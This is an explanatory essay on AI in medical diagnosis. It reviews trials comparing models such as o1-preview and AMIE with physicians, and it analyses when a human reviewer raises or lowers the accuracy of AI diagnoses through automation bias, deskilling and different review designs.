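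On April 30, 2026, *Science* published a study of o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. The model got 78% of a set of hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* right, according to CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems*. The more informative part of the study used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency department.

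The researchers compared the model with attending physicians (senior hospital doctors) at three points: triage on arrival, the first contact with a physician, and admission to a ward or intensive care (Harvard Magazine, *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*). The model and the physicians gave second opinions based on the information in the record, and two other doctors scored these without knowing who had written them. At triage, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians (epocrates). The model also matched or beat the physicians at the later points, but its lead was largest at triage, when the record had the least information.

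This study meets more of the requirements for a fair comparison than the simulations do, because it used real, randomly selected patients, experienced physicians and blinded judges. Its main statistical weakness is its small size. With 76 patients, the difference between 67.1% and 55.3% is nine people, and chance alone could move the model's figure by about 11 points in either direction. The model's true lead at triage could therefore be considerably larger or smaller than the one measured.

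Science Media Centre Spain's *An advanced AI model outperforms medical diagnosis in a study* (2026) notes that the model processed only text, whereas clinicians also rely on what they see and hear. This difference matters most at triage, where the note might say "chest discomfort, 2 hours" while anyone at the bedside could see that the patient is grey, sweating and unable to finish a sentence. The study shows that the model gets more out of a sparse note than a physician does, but not that it would outperform a physician who could see the patient.

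In a crowded emergency department, though, the patient may wait a long time to see a physician. Software that reads every triage note at once could move him up the queue, when the alternative is to keep waiting his turn. Microsoft plans to test its orchestrator on this task next, in the emergency waiting rooms of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

### One hundred patients in a working clinic

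Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE at a primary care practice belonging to the same hospital between April and November 2025. One hundred adults with urgent care appointments chatted with it by text, up to five days before they saw a clinician. A physician acted as a human on the loop, watching each conversation on a shared screen and able to stop it. Eight weeks after the appointment, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read each patient's chart and decided on the final diagnosis.

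AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 90% of the 98 patients who kept their appointments. The final diagnosis was among its first three suggestions for 75% of patients and was its first suggestion for 56%. Other physicians rated the lists and plans from AMIE and the clinicians without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in how appropriate and safe the plans were, but they rated the clinicians' plans as significantly more practical and cost-effective.

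The clinicians had two advantages over AMIE. They could examine the patient and order tests, while AMIE had only typed answers. They had also received AMIE's transcript, including its list of possible diagnoses, before the appointment, although in 16 of the 60 survey replies clinicians said they had no chance to read it. The study therefore compared AI alone with something close to hybrid care, so matching the clinicians was a better result for AMIE than it first appears.

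AMIE may have had an advantage of its own in how the researchers determined the correct diagnoses. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis. If AMIE suggested a viral infection and the clinician agreed, and the patient then recovered, the chart would list a viral infection whether or not that was the cause. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for these patients than for those with a confirming test.

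The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation. They spoke up three times, once to make sure that a patient did not have an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE when it mistook a past operation for a future one. A hundred conversations are too few to rule out a rare danger. If 3% of conversations were bad enough to stop, 100 in a row would still pass without a stop about one time in twenty. The patients were also fairly low-risk, since clinic staff had ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints.

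Much of the strongest evidence is also limited to a single teaching hospital in Boston, Beth Israel Deaconess. Microsoft and the developers of MIRA used emergency records from MIMIC-IV, a research database built from the hospital's records, and AMIE's sessions with patients took place there.

### Nearly ten thousand patients in Kenya

The Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues is far larger, with 9,691 patients, and it measured patient outcomes. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* calls it one of the first randomized trials to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes. The AI only assisted clinicians. According to epocrates, it ran in the background during each visit, checked their notes as they typed and flagged anything that seemed to conflict with national guidelines. Clinicians decided what to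 adopt, and patients never saw the tool. Expert reviewers judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate. With the tool, clinicians' diagnoses, notes and treatment plans improved, but treatment failures within 14 days did not fall significantly.

An earlier study of an AI assistant at the same chain of clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. It estimated that the tool would avert diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. The trial gives reason to doubt that each averted error would spare a patient harm. A clinician who diagnoses a bad cold as bronchitis has made an error, but correcting it changes nothing for the patient if the advice is to rest and drink plenty either way. Other errors, such as missing early diabetes, matter, but their effects would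 not show up within 14 days.

### People who ask a chatbot on their own

Almost a quarter of the patients in the Boston clinic had already used a chatbot for their own health. People who do this at home have no physician watching the screen and often no appointment afterwards. The result depends on the model's medical knowledge and on whether the person mentions the right facts and acts sensibly on the answer. epocrates calls this exchange between model and user "a known failure point", which studies based on written cases mostly leave out.

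CNA's article gives the example of a 65-year-old woman who gets winded on her morning walks and feels unusually tired. A chatbot tells her that the cause could be her heart, which is a good answer. But suppose she also has tightness in her chest and doesn't mention it because she thinks it is indigestion. A chatbot that asks about her chest may tell her to go to hospital, while one that only answers her question may suggest a blood test for anaemia. The second chatbot could still get full marks on a written case that mentioned the tightness.

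Brodeur and colleagues cite early evidence that language models sometimes undertriage, meaning they treat an urgent problem as less urgent than it is, and that patients cannot always tell adequate medical advice from inadequate advice. This combination is dangerous because a patient who is wrongly reassured may not be able to tell that the advice is wrong. A chatbot that is usually right could therefore still be unsafe to rely on for chest pain.

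A system's design can reduce the risk. AMIE chooses questions to fill gaps in the information it has collected, then summarizes that information and asks the patient to correct it before giving an opinion. But its good safety record in Boston does not apply to people at home, because no triage nurse has sent the emergencies elsewhere. Someone who cannot get an appointment might still do better using a chatbot than searching the web or waiting.

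### Naming a disease and deciding what to do about it

Andrew Parsons, the University of Virginia physician who wrote the CNA article, argues that diagnosis suits AI because it is largely pattern matching. Experienced doctors compare each patient with "illness scripts", their mental summaries of what a disease looks like, who gets it and how it develops. Management, which means deciding what to test, treat and monitor, often has several reasonable answers.

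Parsons imagines two men of 68, Marcus and Tomas, with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. Each can have surgery or radiation now, with a risk of incontinence and sexual problems, or have regular tests and treat the cancer only if it grows. In a 15-year study he cites, fewer than 3 in 100 men died of the cancer whichever option they had, though it spread about twice as often under monitoring. Marcus is otherwise healthy and cannot bear to live with an untreated cancer, so he chooses treatment. Tomas has advanced heart failure, which is likely to kill him first, and he has seen radiation leave a friend diminished. His doctor recommends monitoring. An AI that correctly diagnosed both men would not have settled their hardest decision, which was whether to treat the cancer now.

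Parsons is right that the diagnosis does not determine the treatment, but the example is weaker evidence that a human must help choose it. Tomas's heart failure is in his records, and Marcus could tell a chatbot that he dreads waiting, just as he told his doctor. The doctor has known these men for years and may notice what they don't think to say, which gives her an advantage. Many patients don't have a doctor who knows them this well. In the Boston study, the urgent care clinician was not necessarily the patient's usual one.

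AI has also done well in tests of management. In the 159 consultations with actors, AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases and the primary care physicians in 37%, according to epocrates. A newer version managed 100 invented cases over several visits. Nature Asia reports that it reasoned about management as well as 21 primary care physicians did, and that its treatments and tests were more precise and closer to clinical guidelines. However, the researchers had designed the cases around British guidelines, and AMIE could look up guidelines while it worked. Closeness to guidelines is a reasonable measure when they give one answer, but it can't distinguish good advice from bad for Marcus and Tomas, because both options are acceptable.

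In 2023, researchers tested AI with real patients on one narrow task, adjusting insulin doses. They randomly assigned people with type 2 diabetes to either a voice-based AI or standard care, in which physicians adjusted the dose. Medical Economics reports that the AI group reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for the standard-care group. The task suits software because everyone agrees on the goal, a blood sugar reading soon shows whether the last change worked, and a program can adjust the dose more often than a busy clinic can.

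The Boston clinicians' lead on practicality fits this explanation. A medically sound plan can still call for a scan the patient can't afford or a specialist who has no appointments for months. Clinicians learn such facts by working in a place, but AMIE had little access to them. Rajiva Gupta, the physician who wrote the Hindustan Times article, makes the same point about cost and adds that automating a diagnosis doesn't determine whether a treatment is tolerable or even wanted. Developers could give an AI prices and appointment schedules, but the AI, like a physician, would still have to ask the patient whether he wants the treatment.

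### Which tasks AI already does better

The evidence that AI outperforms physicians is strongest for naming a disease from written information. Microsoft's orchestrator, MIRA and o1-preview all did better than physicians on this task. In a further study described in Medical Economics, o3 put the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 internists on 302 of them. Different research groups found this advantage with different models, and Microsoft's system kept a large lead when the physicians could use references. AI's superiority over generalists on this task is established about as well as tests on paper can establish it, but few of these studies compared AI with specialists in their own field, so superiority over them is not established. One randomized trial also favours AI for adjusting insulin towards a fixed target.

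AI may also be better than clinicians at several other tasks, but the evidence is weaker. AMIE took better histories than physicians did, but the patients were actors. In a simulation, Microsoft's system chose cheaper tests than physicians did. In a study of 76 people, the o1 model was better at judging emergency patients from a triage note. For fictional patients, AI wrote treatment plans that followed guidelines more closely than clinicians' plans did. In the Boston clinic, which had real patients, neither AI nor clinicians were clearly better at diagnosis.

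Clinicians in the Boston study were better at making practical, cost-effective plans. Medical Economics notes that physicians in recent studies still matched or beat AI on some cases with atypical features, where an experienced doctor may sense that something doesn't fit. Clinicians also still do the physical examination, almost by default. MIRA could request examination findings because a clinician had already examined the patient and recorded them. If the man with the cough has a swollen gland in his neck, someone would have to feel for it before any of these systems could consider it.

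## What a human reviewer adds to or takes from an AI diagnosis

Suppose software reads the record of the man with the cough, names lung cancer as the most likely cause and sends its answer to a clinician for approval. If she approves every answer, she has no effect on accuracy. If she changes some, she will correct some of the software's mistakes but also replace some of its correct answers with wrong ones. Her patients benefit only if her corrections outweigh the errors she introduces.

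### Counting repaired and spoiled answers

Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases it gets right. The reviewer's correction rate, *r*, is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that she puts right. Her wrong-override rate, *w*, is the share of its correct outputs that she changes into wrong ones. (In the earlier comparison of misses and false alarms, *w* stood for a weight of harm. Here it is a rate.)

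After her review, the correct answers are the AI's correct outputs that she did not spoil, *a*(1 − *w*), and its wrong outputs that she repaired, (1 − *a*)*r*. The accuracy after review is therefore

*a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

and review raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*)*r* is greater than *aw*. Take a reviewer who repairs 40% of the AI's errors and spoils 3% of its correct answers, and give her 1,000 cases.

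| | AI right in 90% of cases | AI right in 97% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before review | 900 | 970 |
| Errors she repairs | 40 | 12 |
| Correct answers she spoils | 27 | 29 |
| Correct after review | 913 | 953 |

The reviewer's skill is the same in both columns, but the better AI leaves her fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change to wrong ones. Her review lowers overall accuracy once the AI's own accuracy exceeds *r*/(*r* + *w*), which for her is about 93%.

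Emanuel remarked that a correction becomes more likely to be a mistake as the system improves, and the arithmetic shows why. With the weaker AI, 27 of the 67 changes that matter (40%) make the answer worse. With the stronger AI, 29 of 41 (71%) do.

The table holds *r* and *w* constant as the AI improves, but they may change. A reviewer who knows that the system is nearly always right may override it less. If her wrong-override rate fell to 1%, she would spoil about 10 answers and repair 12, so she would be useful again. But the few errors that a very good system still makes may also fool clinicians, in which case *r* would fall as well. To decide whether to keep the reviewer, a hospital therefore has to measure *r* and *w* as well as the AI's accuracy.

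Asking reviewers to be more sceptical can make diagnoses less accurate. Suppose the reviewer of the 97% accurate system becomes warier, correcting 60% of its errors but overturning 8% of its correct answers. In 1,000 cases, she would correct 18 errors and introduce 78. A more trusting colleague who corrects only 20% of the errors and overturns 0.5% of the correct answers would correct 6 and introduce 5, a net gain of one. This is one reason why a human on the loop, who rarely steps in, could do less damage than a human in the loop.

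### When a reviewer who lowers accuracy is worth keeping

The formula counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes do far more harm than others. With the 97% system, the reviewer corrects 12 errors and introduces 29, so she reduces total harm only if the average error she corrects is more than about 2.4 times as harmful as the average error she introduces.

The reviewer can make the service safer even if she makes it less accurate. Suppose that 2 of her 12 corrections are cases of meningitis that the AI had called flu, that each would have done 50 times as much harm as a minor error, and that the other 10 are minor. If a minor error counts as one unit of harm, her corrections prevent 110 units. If all 29 of her own mistakes are minor, such as calling a bad cold bronchitis, they cause 29 units of harm, so her review prevents 81 units overall.

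But if she also dismisses two correct warnings of cancer, each doing as much harm as a missed case of meningitis, her mistakes do 127 units of harm, which outweighs the good she does. Defenders of human review, who often point to the rare disaster a clinician would catch, also have to count the rare disasters that clinicians would cause.

A hospital could let the reviewer add a test or make a case more urgent on her own, but require a colleague's agreement before she cancels a warning. Most of her mistakes would then be false alarms, which still cause worry and needless biopsies. It would be harder to measure whether she catches enough grave errors to justify her role. If she catches about two in every 1,000 cases, an audit of 1,000 cases could easily find none or five, so the hospital would need to audit many thousands.

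### What the pooled studies found

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from medicine and other fields that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

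The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, adding the AI improved performance by 0.46 standard deviations over people alone, but when the AI outperformed people, adding people reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. The JAMA essay relies on this pattern.

In one set of experiments in the pool, the same researchers used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. On pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI and when to overrule it.

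The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so most used older systems than the ones now in dispute. Some participants were doctors, but others were students or people doing small paid tasks online. The results varied so much that the average is a poor prediction for any particular clinic. Still, there is a reason to expect a similar pattern with newer systems, since a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors for a reviewer to correct.

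*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarizes Liu and colleagues' 2025 meta-analysis of 52 health care studies. According to that summary, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians using AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

Pooled evidence on language models is limited. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies but could pool only two for diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with the model were 1.59 times as likely to be right as those without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, so the model could have made them much less accurate or much more. Scores that combined diagnosis and management rose by about five percentage points, again in two studies. In studies that also tested AI alone, clinicians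 with the model did not always do better than the AI.

This literature can easily give a rosier impression. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, about 86% of which reported positive findings on their chosen outcomes. Most of the comparisons were with clinicians who had no AI. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that made this comparison, only 36 also reported how the AI performed alone. A hospital can use the comparison with unaided doctors to decide whether to give its doctors an AI, but it needs the comparison with unaided AI to decide whether to keep the doctor.

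### The GPT-4 trial and what came after it

In the best-known experiment in this dispute, a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half had only those sources. Sánchez reports median scores for diagnostic reasoning of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 by itself scored 92%. The physicians with GPT-4 were not significantly faster, taking 519 seconds per case compared with 565, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

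*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that results like this contradict what specialists call the "fundamental theorem of informatics", the old assumption that a person with a computer outperforms either alone. It adds that many participants in these studies had never used such a system before, which suggests that practice or better software might help.

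*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reused the 2024 cases and scoring in 2026 with 70 clinicians. The trial kept GPT-4 but changed its instructions. The clinician and the AI each analysed the case, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed and criticized each diagnosis. Clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted the AI after giving their own answer, and 85% when they saw its answer first. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly higher.

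Most of the gap between assisted physicians and AI in the 2024 trial may therefore have come from how they worked together. But the second-opinion group scored the 75% before consulting the AI, so some of their improvement could have come from looking at the case again. Seventy clinicians are also too few to show that the hybrid and the AI were equal.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) used harder cases and a newer model. Ninety-seven participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, could name up to three diagnoses for each case. They included the right one 37.2% of the time without AI and 57.5% of the time with suggestions from GPT-5. GPT-5 alone included it 77.1% of the time. Bentegeac and colleagues also cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country,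 where physicians who had taken a course in using AI scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one.

Sánchez describes the GPT-4 trial as the only randomized trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but this was no longer true when the review came out. The later trials overturn the GPT-4 trial's finding that access to a language model doesn't help physicians. They do not overturn its finding that physicians with the AI do no better than the AI alone, which was also true of Everett's and Bentegeac's clinicians.

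### Where the two together do better

Combining clinicians and AI does work better than using either alone in some image-reading tasks, where clinicians are already good and the software makes different mistakes. Among the studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, AI for finding bleeding inside the skull worked best as a second reader beside a radiologist. AI also helped clinicians find more rib and chest abnormalities on X-rays without raising more false alarms. *Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* describes a study in which AI drafted chest X-ray reports for people to check. This made reporting faster and detection more sensitive without lowering overall quality. Tschandl and colleagues (2020) found that clinicians with AI support diagnosed skin lesions more accurately than either clinicians or AI alone.

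analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that groups of several people and several AI systems gave the most reliable diagnoses, and that adding even one AI to a group of people helped substantially. The researchers attribute this to humans and AI making systematically different errors, so one can often make up for the other's mistakes. They tested only written cases, and few patients have several doctors and several AIs to diagnose them.

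Less experienced clinicians usually gain most from AI. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, which concerned strokes, non-specialists chose the right treatment 60% of the time alone and 84.6% with AI support, while the improvement among experts was not statistically significant. Such results show what the AI adds to the novice, though people sometimes cite them as evidence for human review. A novice probably adds least to the AI, because someone who often misses the diagnosis is poorly placed to notice when the AI has missed it. A rural clinic could therefore have strong reasons to give AI to its junior doctors without having good reasons to make them approve its answers.

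### Accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes reviewers correct fewer of the AI's errors. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong.

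| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is *r*, the correction rate. Subtracting the middle column from 100% gives *w*, the share of correct suggestions that reviewers turned into wrong ratings. The very experienced radiologists were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct, so their *w* is 17.7%. By the formula, even these radiologists would improve an AI only if it was right less than about 72% of the time.

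That figure isn't a reliable estimate for a real clinic. The radiologists had to choose an exact category on a scale, and being one category off may not change what happens to the woman. They may also have been less careful because nobody's health depended on their ratings. Still, the experiment shows that experience helped but didn't solve the problem.

An AI can also mislead reviewers by failing to mark a cancer. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. They apparently took unmarked images to be safe. The study was small and the researchers chose a set of cases with unusually many errors, but the result is worrying because a reviewer is supposed to catch the cancers that the AI misses.

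When other researchers attributed the same wrong advice to either an AI or a human expert, it lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount. Training does not fully protect physicians from bad advice. In a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received deliberately flawed suggestions still reasoned less accurately than those who did not. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

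Some apparent automation bias is the doctor and the AI independently making the same mistake. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 voice consultations with a simulated patient. When the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. The difference could be due to chance. Either way, the matches made without seeing the suggestion are a problem for review, because a clinician can't be expected to correct an error she would have made herself.

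Overall, these doctors did better with the AI. Their first three diagnoses included the right one 74.6% of the time with it, compared with 62.3% without it. One of the study's authors is from the company that makes the assistant, and the doctors without it were not allowed to look anything up.

Bentegeac's participants mostly made the opposite mistake. They gave their own diagnoses before seeing GPT-5's. In 178 cases they were wrong and GPT-5 was right, but they corrected themselves in only 85. In the other 93, they kept a wrong answer after seeing the right one, which has the same effect as overriding a correct AI diagnosis. Wrong suggestions led them to change only one of the 69 answers they had initially got right.

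Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when the machine is known to be more accurate, could explain some of those 93 cases. But the participants may not have known how accurate GPT-5 was on such cases, and it is reasonable to doubt an adviser with no track record. The timing of the suggestion may also matter. The kidney doctors had committed to an answer before they saw the suggestion, while the radiologists could see it as they read. People in both experiments tended to stay with the first answer they had.

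Reviewers also find it hard to stay vigilant when errors are rare. Suppose a clinician approves 50 AI outputs a day and 1% of them are wrong. She will meet one error every two working days on average, and because 99 of every 100 checks find nothing wrong, she will learn to see checking as unnecessary. Dratsch and colleagues made their first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would come to trust the system, and a good AI will build the same trust over months. Its reviewer may be bored and inattentive when a dangerous case arrives.

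Accepting an AI's assessment is also less work than overriding it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool marks it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the warning, the patient has a biopsy he may not need. If she overrides it, she must document her reasons, reassure him and risk blame if the tool was right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that patients cannot rely on a clinician in the loop as a failsafe, because clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention.

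Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. Strong and colleagues found 53 studies of such features in health care. Many reported better accuracy or understanding, but 22 reported that some explanations burdened clinicians or made them rely on the AI too much. Developers often hope that explanations will help clinicians tell good outputs from bad, but an explanation can also make a wrong answer persuasive.

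### When the reviewer loses her skill

A reviewer may also get worse with time because she no longer does the work herself. This deskilling lowers her correction rate, *r*, and a fairly small fall can make review harmful overall. Suppose an AI is right in 920 of 1,000 cases and the reviewer wrongly changes 3% of its correct answers, or 28. If she corrects 40% of its 80 errors, or 32, review produces a net gain of 4 correct diagnoses. If her correction rate falls by about a fifth, to 32%, she corrects only 26, and review produces a net loss of 2.

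The proportion in this example comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopy in four Polish centres, the most direct evidence on deskilling so far. Endoscopists there had begun to use software that marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Sánchez reports that the share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study covered 1,443 procedures by 19 experienced endoscopists.

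Sánchez treats this only as an early signal. The study was not a randomized trial, so the patients who had a colonoscopy without the software after it was introduced may have differed from earlier patients, and the season or some other change in the clinics could have affected the results. Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose knowledge. She may instead have got used to waiting for the software's marks, a habit that might disappear after a few weeks without the software.

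Doctors find more adenomas while using the same kind of software. In two randomized trials, detection was 54.8% with the software and 40.4% without it, and 29.1% with it and 20.3% without it. A patient whose doctor uses the software every time is probably better off even if the doctor's unaided skill declines. The decline matters when the software is unavailable. It also matters for review, because a reviewer has to notice what the software did not mark.

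The colonoscopy example doesn't apply directly to a physician who checks written diagnoses. She may learn from a system that shows her why a rare disease fits, and practising with a good AI could make her better at diagnosing without it. Whether she gains or loses skill probably depends on whether she has to think before she sees the answer. Sánchez suggests that hospitals could monitor how often clinicians disagree with the AI and test how well they work without it. Hospitals could also mix in a few old cases with known answers and deliberately wrong AI outputs to measure *r* directly.

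### Changing what the reviewer sees and when

Hospitals have options between a clinician who approves everything and no clinician at all. The simplest is to change whether the clinician or the AI answers first. If she answers first, she forms an independent opinion but may be reluctant to change it. If the AI answers first, she is more likely to accept both its correct and its wrong answers, so *w* and *r* probably both fall. This trade-off improves as the AI becomes more accurate.

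The evidence is mixed on when clinicians should see the AI's answer. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that, in Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis, clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one worked first and then handed over to the other. In Everett's trial, total scores were similar in both orders, but clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

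Everett and colleagues also found that the clinician and GPT-4 influenced each other. When GPT-4 saw the clinician's answer before giving its own, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of her initial diagnoses in 48% of the sampled cases. When GPT-4 answered first, all three overlapped in 3%. A second opinion is less useful than it appears if it was formed after seeing the first. Developers could avoid this by withholding the clinician's answer until the AI has finished its own.

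A larger gain may come from reviewing fewer cases. Strong and colleagues describe systems that handle most cases and pass selected ones to clinicians. In the earlier example, the AI is right in 970 of 1,000 cases. If it marks 100 cases as uncertain and these contain 20 of its 30 errors, the reviewer with *r* = 40% and *w* = 3% sees only those 100. She corrects 8 errors and makes about 2 of the 80 correct answers wrong, which leaves about 976 correct, compared with 953 if she reviewed everything. She would also have ten times as long for each case and would meet an error in one case in 5 instead of one in 33, which should keep her alert.

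Under this design, nobody checks the ten errors the AI made with confidence. If they include the missed meningitis, the gain in accuracy hardly makes up for it. The design depends on how well the AI's confidence matches its accuracy, so a hospital would have to test that separately and keep checking a random sample of the confident answers.

Breast screening offers the strongest evidence that a service can safely use fewer human readings. In MASAI, the Swedish trial, software scored each mammogram for risk. Most went to one radiologist and only the highest-scoring ones to two, while in the comparison group two radiologists read every mammogram. Among about 106,000 women, the results that Sánchez reports were:

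| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, but the result was enough to show that the AI-supported programme was not meaningfully worse. This is much better evidence than any of the experiments with written cases, because the trial followed real women to see which cancers appeared later. However, a radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports replacing the second reader for most women but doesn't show what would happen without the first.

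The clinician and the AI could also do different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate subtasks in advance. On average, the combination outperformed the better party alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but the confidence interval was wide enough to include a loss. The idea is still attractive for diagnosis because the clinician could contribute a fact that the software lacks, rather than a competing judgment on facts it already has. For example, she could feel the neck of the man with the cough, record the swollen gland and leave the conclusion to the software. If she missed the gland, though, the software would have no way to detect the omission.

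Google has tried having the AI talk to the patient and a physician decide afterwards. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE that takes the patient's history but may not give the patient a diagnosis or personal advice. A separate AI agent checks each reply for forbidden advice. The system then writes a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis, a plan and a draft message to the patient. A physician reads these when she has time, edits them, and either approves the message or arranges to speak to the patient herself.

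In 60 scenarios with actors, the researchers compared AMIE with nurse practitioners and physician assistants, and with early-career physicians, all working under the same restrictions and similar oversight. AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans, and the decisions the overseeing physicians finally approved were better too. Oversight took less of a physician's time than a full consultation had in earlier work.

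Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the clinicians were working in an unfamiliar way and would probably do better in ordinary practice. Every group had an overseeing physician, so comparing the groups doesn't show whether the physicians improved AMIE's answers or made some of them worse. The design lets one physician supervise many more consultations than she could conduct, but it doesn't by itself stop her from approving notes without reading them properly when she has dozens to review.

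### When the clinician and the system disagree

Whatever the design, a clinician will sometimes think an AI's answer is wrong. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses an invented case. A 75-year-old with kidney disease and a history of gut bleeding arrives short of breath, and a scan shows a small blood clot in the lung. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the physician, Dr. Parker, would rather give no drug and watch the patient closely.

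Pozzi and colleagues reject three general rules for such cases. If clinicians always defer to the AI, they waste what only they know, such as how stable the patient looks and how much he fears another bleed. If they may overrule it whenever they think it "necessary", as many guidelines say, they get no help in deciding when that is and may discard a correct answer. If every disagreement goes to a second physician, treatment for a dangerous clot may come too late, and the second physician may propose a third option.

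They recommend asking what the disagreement is about. Dr. Parker and the system may have different evidence, give different weight to the same evidence, or differ over which risk is worse. Depending on which it is, she could repeat a test, look for more information, or change her plan without adopting the system's. She might settle on a short course of blood thinners, an option she had not considered.

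This is sensible advice for treatment, where there is often a middle course. It is harder to apply to many diagnoses, because a radiologist can't choose a middle course between a tumour and a healthy lung, although she can order another scan. The invented system also performs only about as well as clinicians. If careful tests had shown it to be clearly better at the task, Dr. Parker would have more reason to start from its answer. Pozzi and colleagues think claims of AI superiority are often inflated, which is a reason to demand good tests but doesn't justify ignoring the results.

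They also decline to offer a standard procedure, but leaving each case to the clinician's discretion leads clinicians to replace correct answers with wrong ones. A clinician could at least begin by asking what information she has that the system lacked. She has a strong reason to depart from its answer if she has felt a swollen gland that is missing from the record, and a weaker one if she has only the same image and a feeling that the software is wrong. Pozzi and colleagues would object that such a feeling can come from long experience. It can, and a hospital could test this by recording how often overrides based on such feelings turn out to be right.

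When time allows, a second opinion is more useful than they suggest. Suppose an override of the 97% system takes effect only if a second clinician with the same *r* and *w* independently reaches the same conclusion. If their errors are unrelated, the pair repairs 16% of the AI's errors and spoils only 0.09% of its correct answers. In 1,000 cases, they repair about 5 and spoil about 1, whereas one clinician alone repaired 12 and spoiled 29. The benefit would be smaller in practice because clinicians often make the same mistakes. The second clinician would be needed only for the few cases where the first wanted to change the AI's answer. This arrangement would suit a mammogram that can wait until morning, but not an emergency such as a clot in the lung at midnight.

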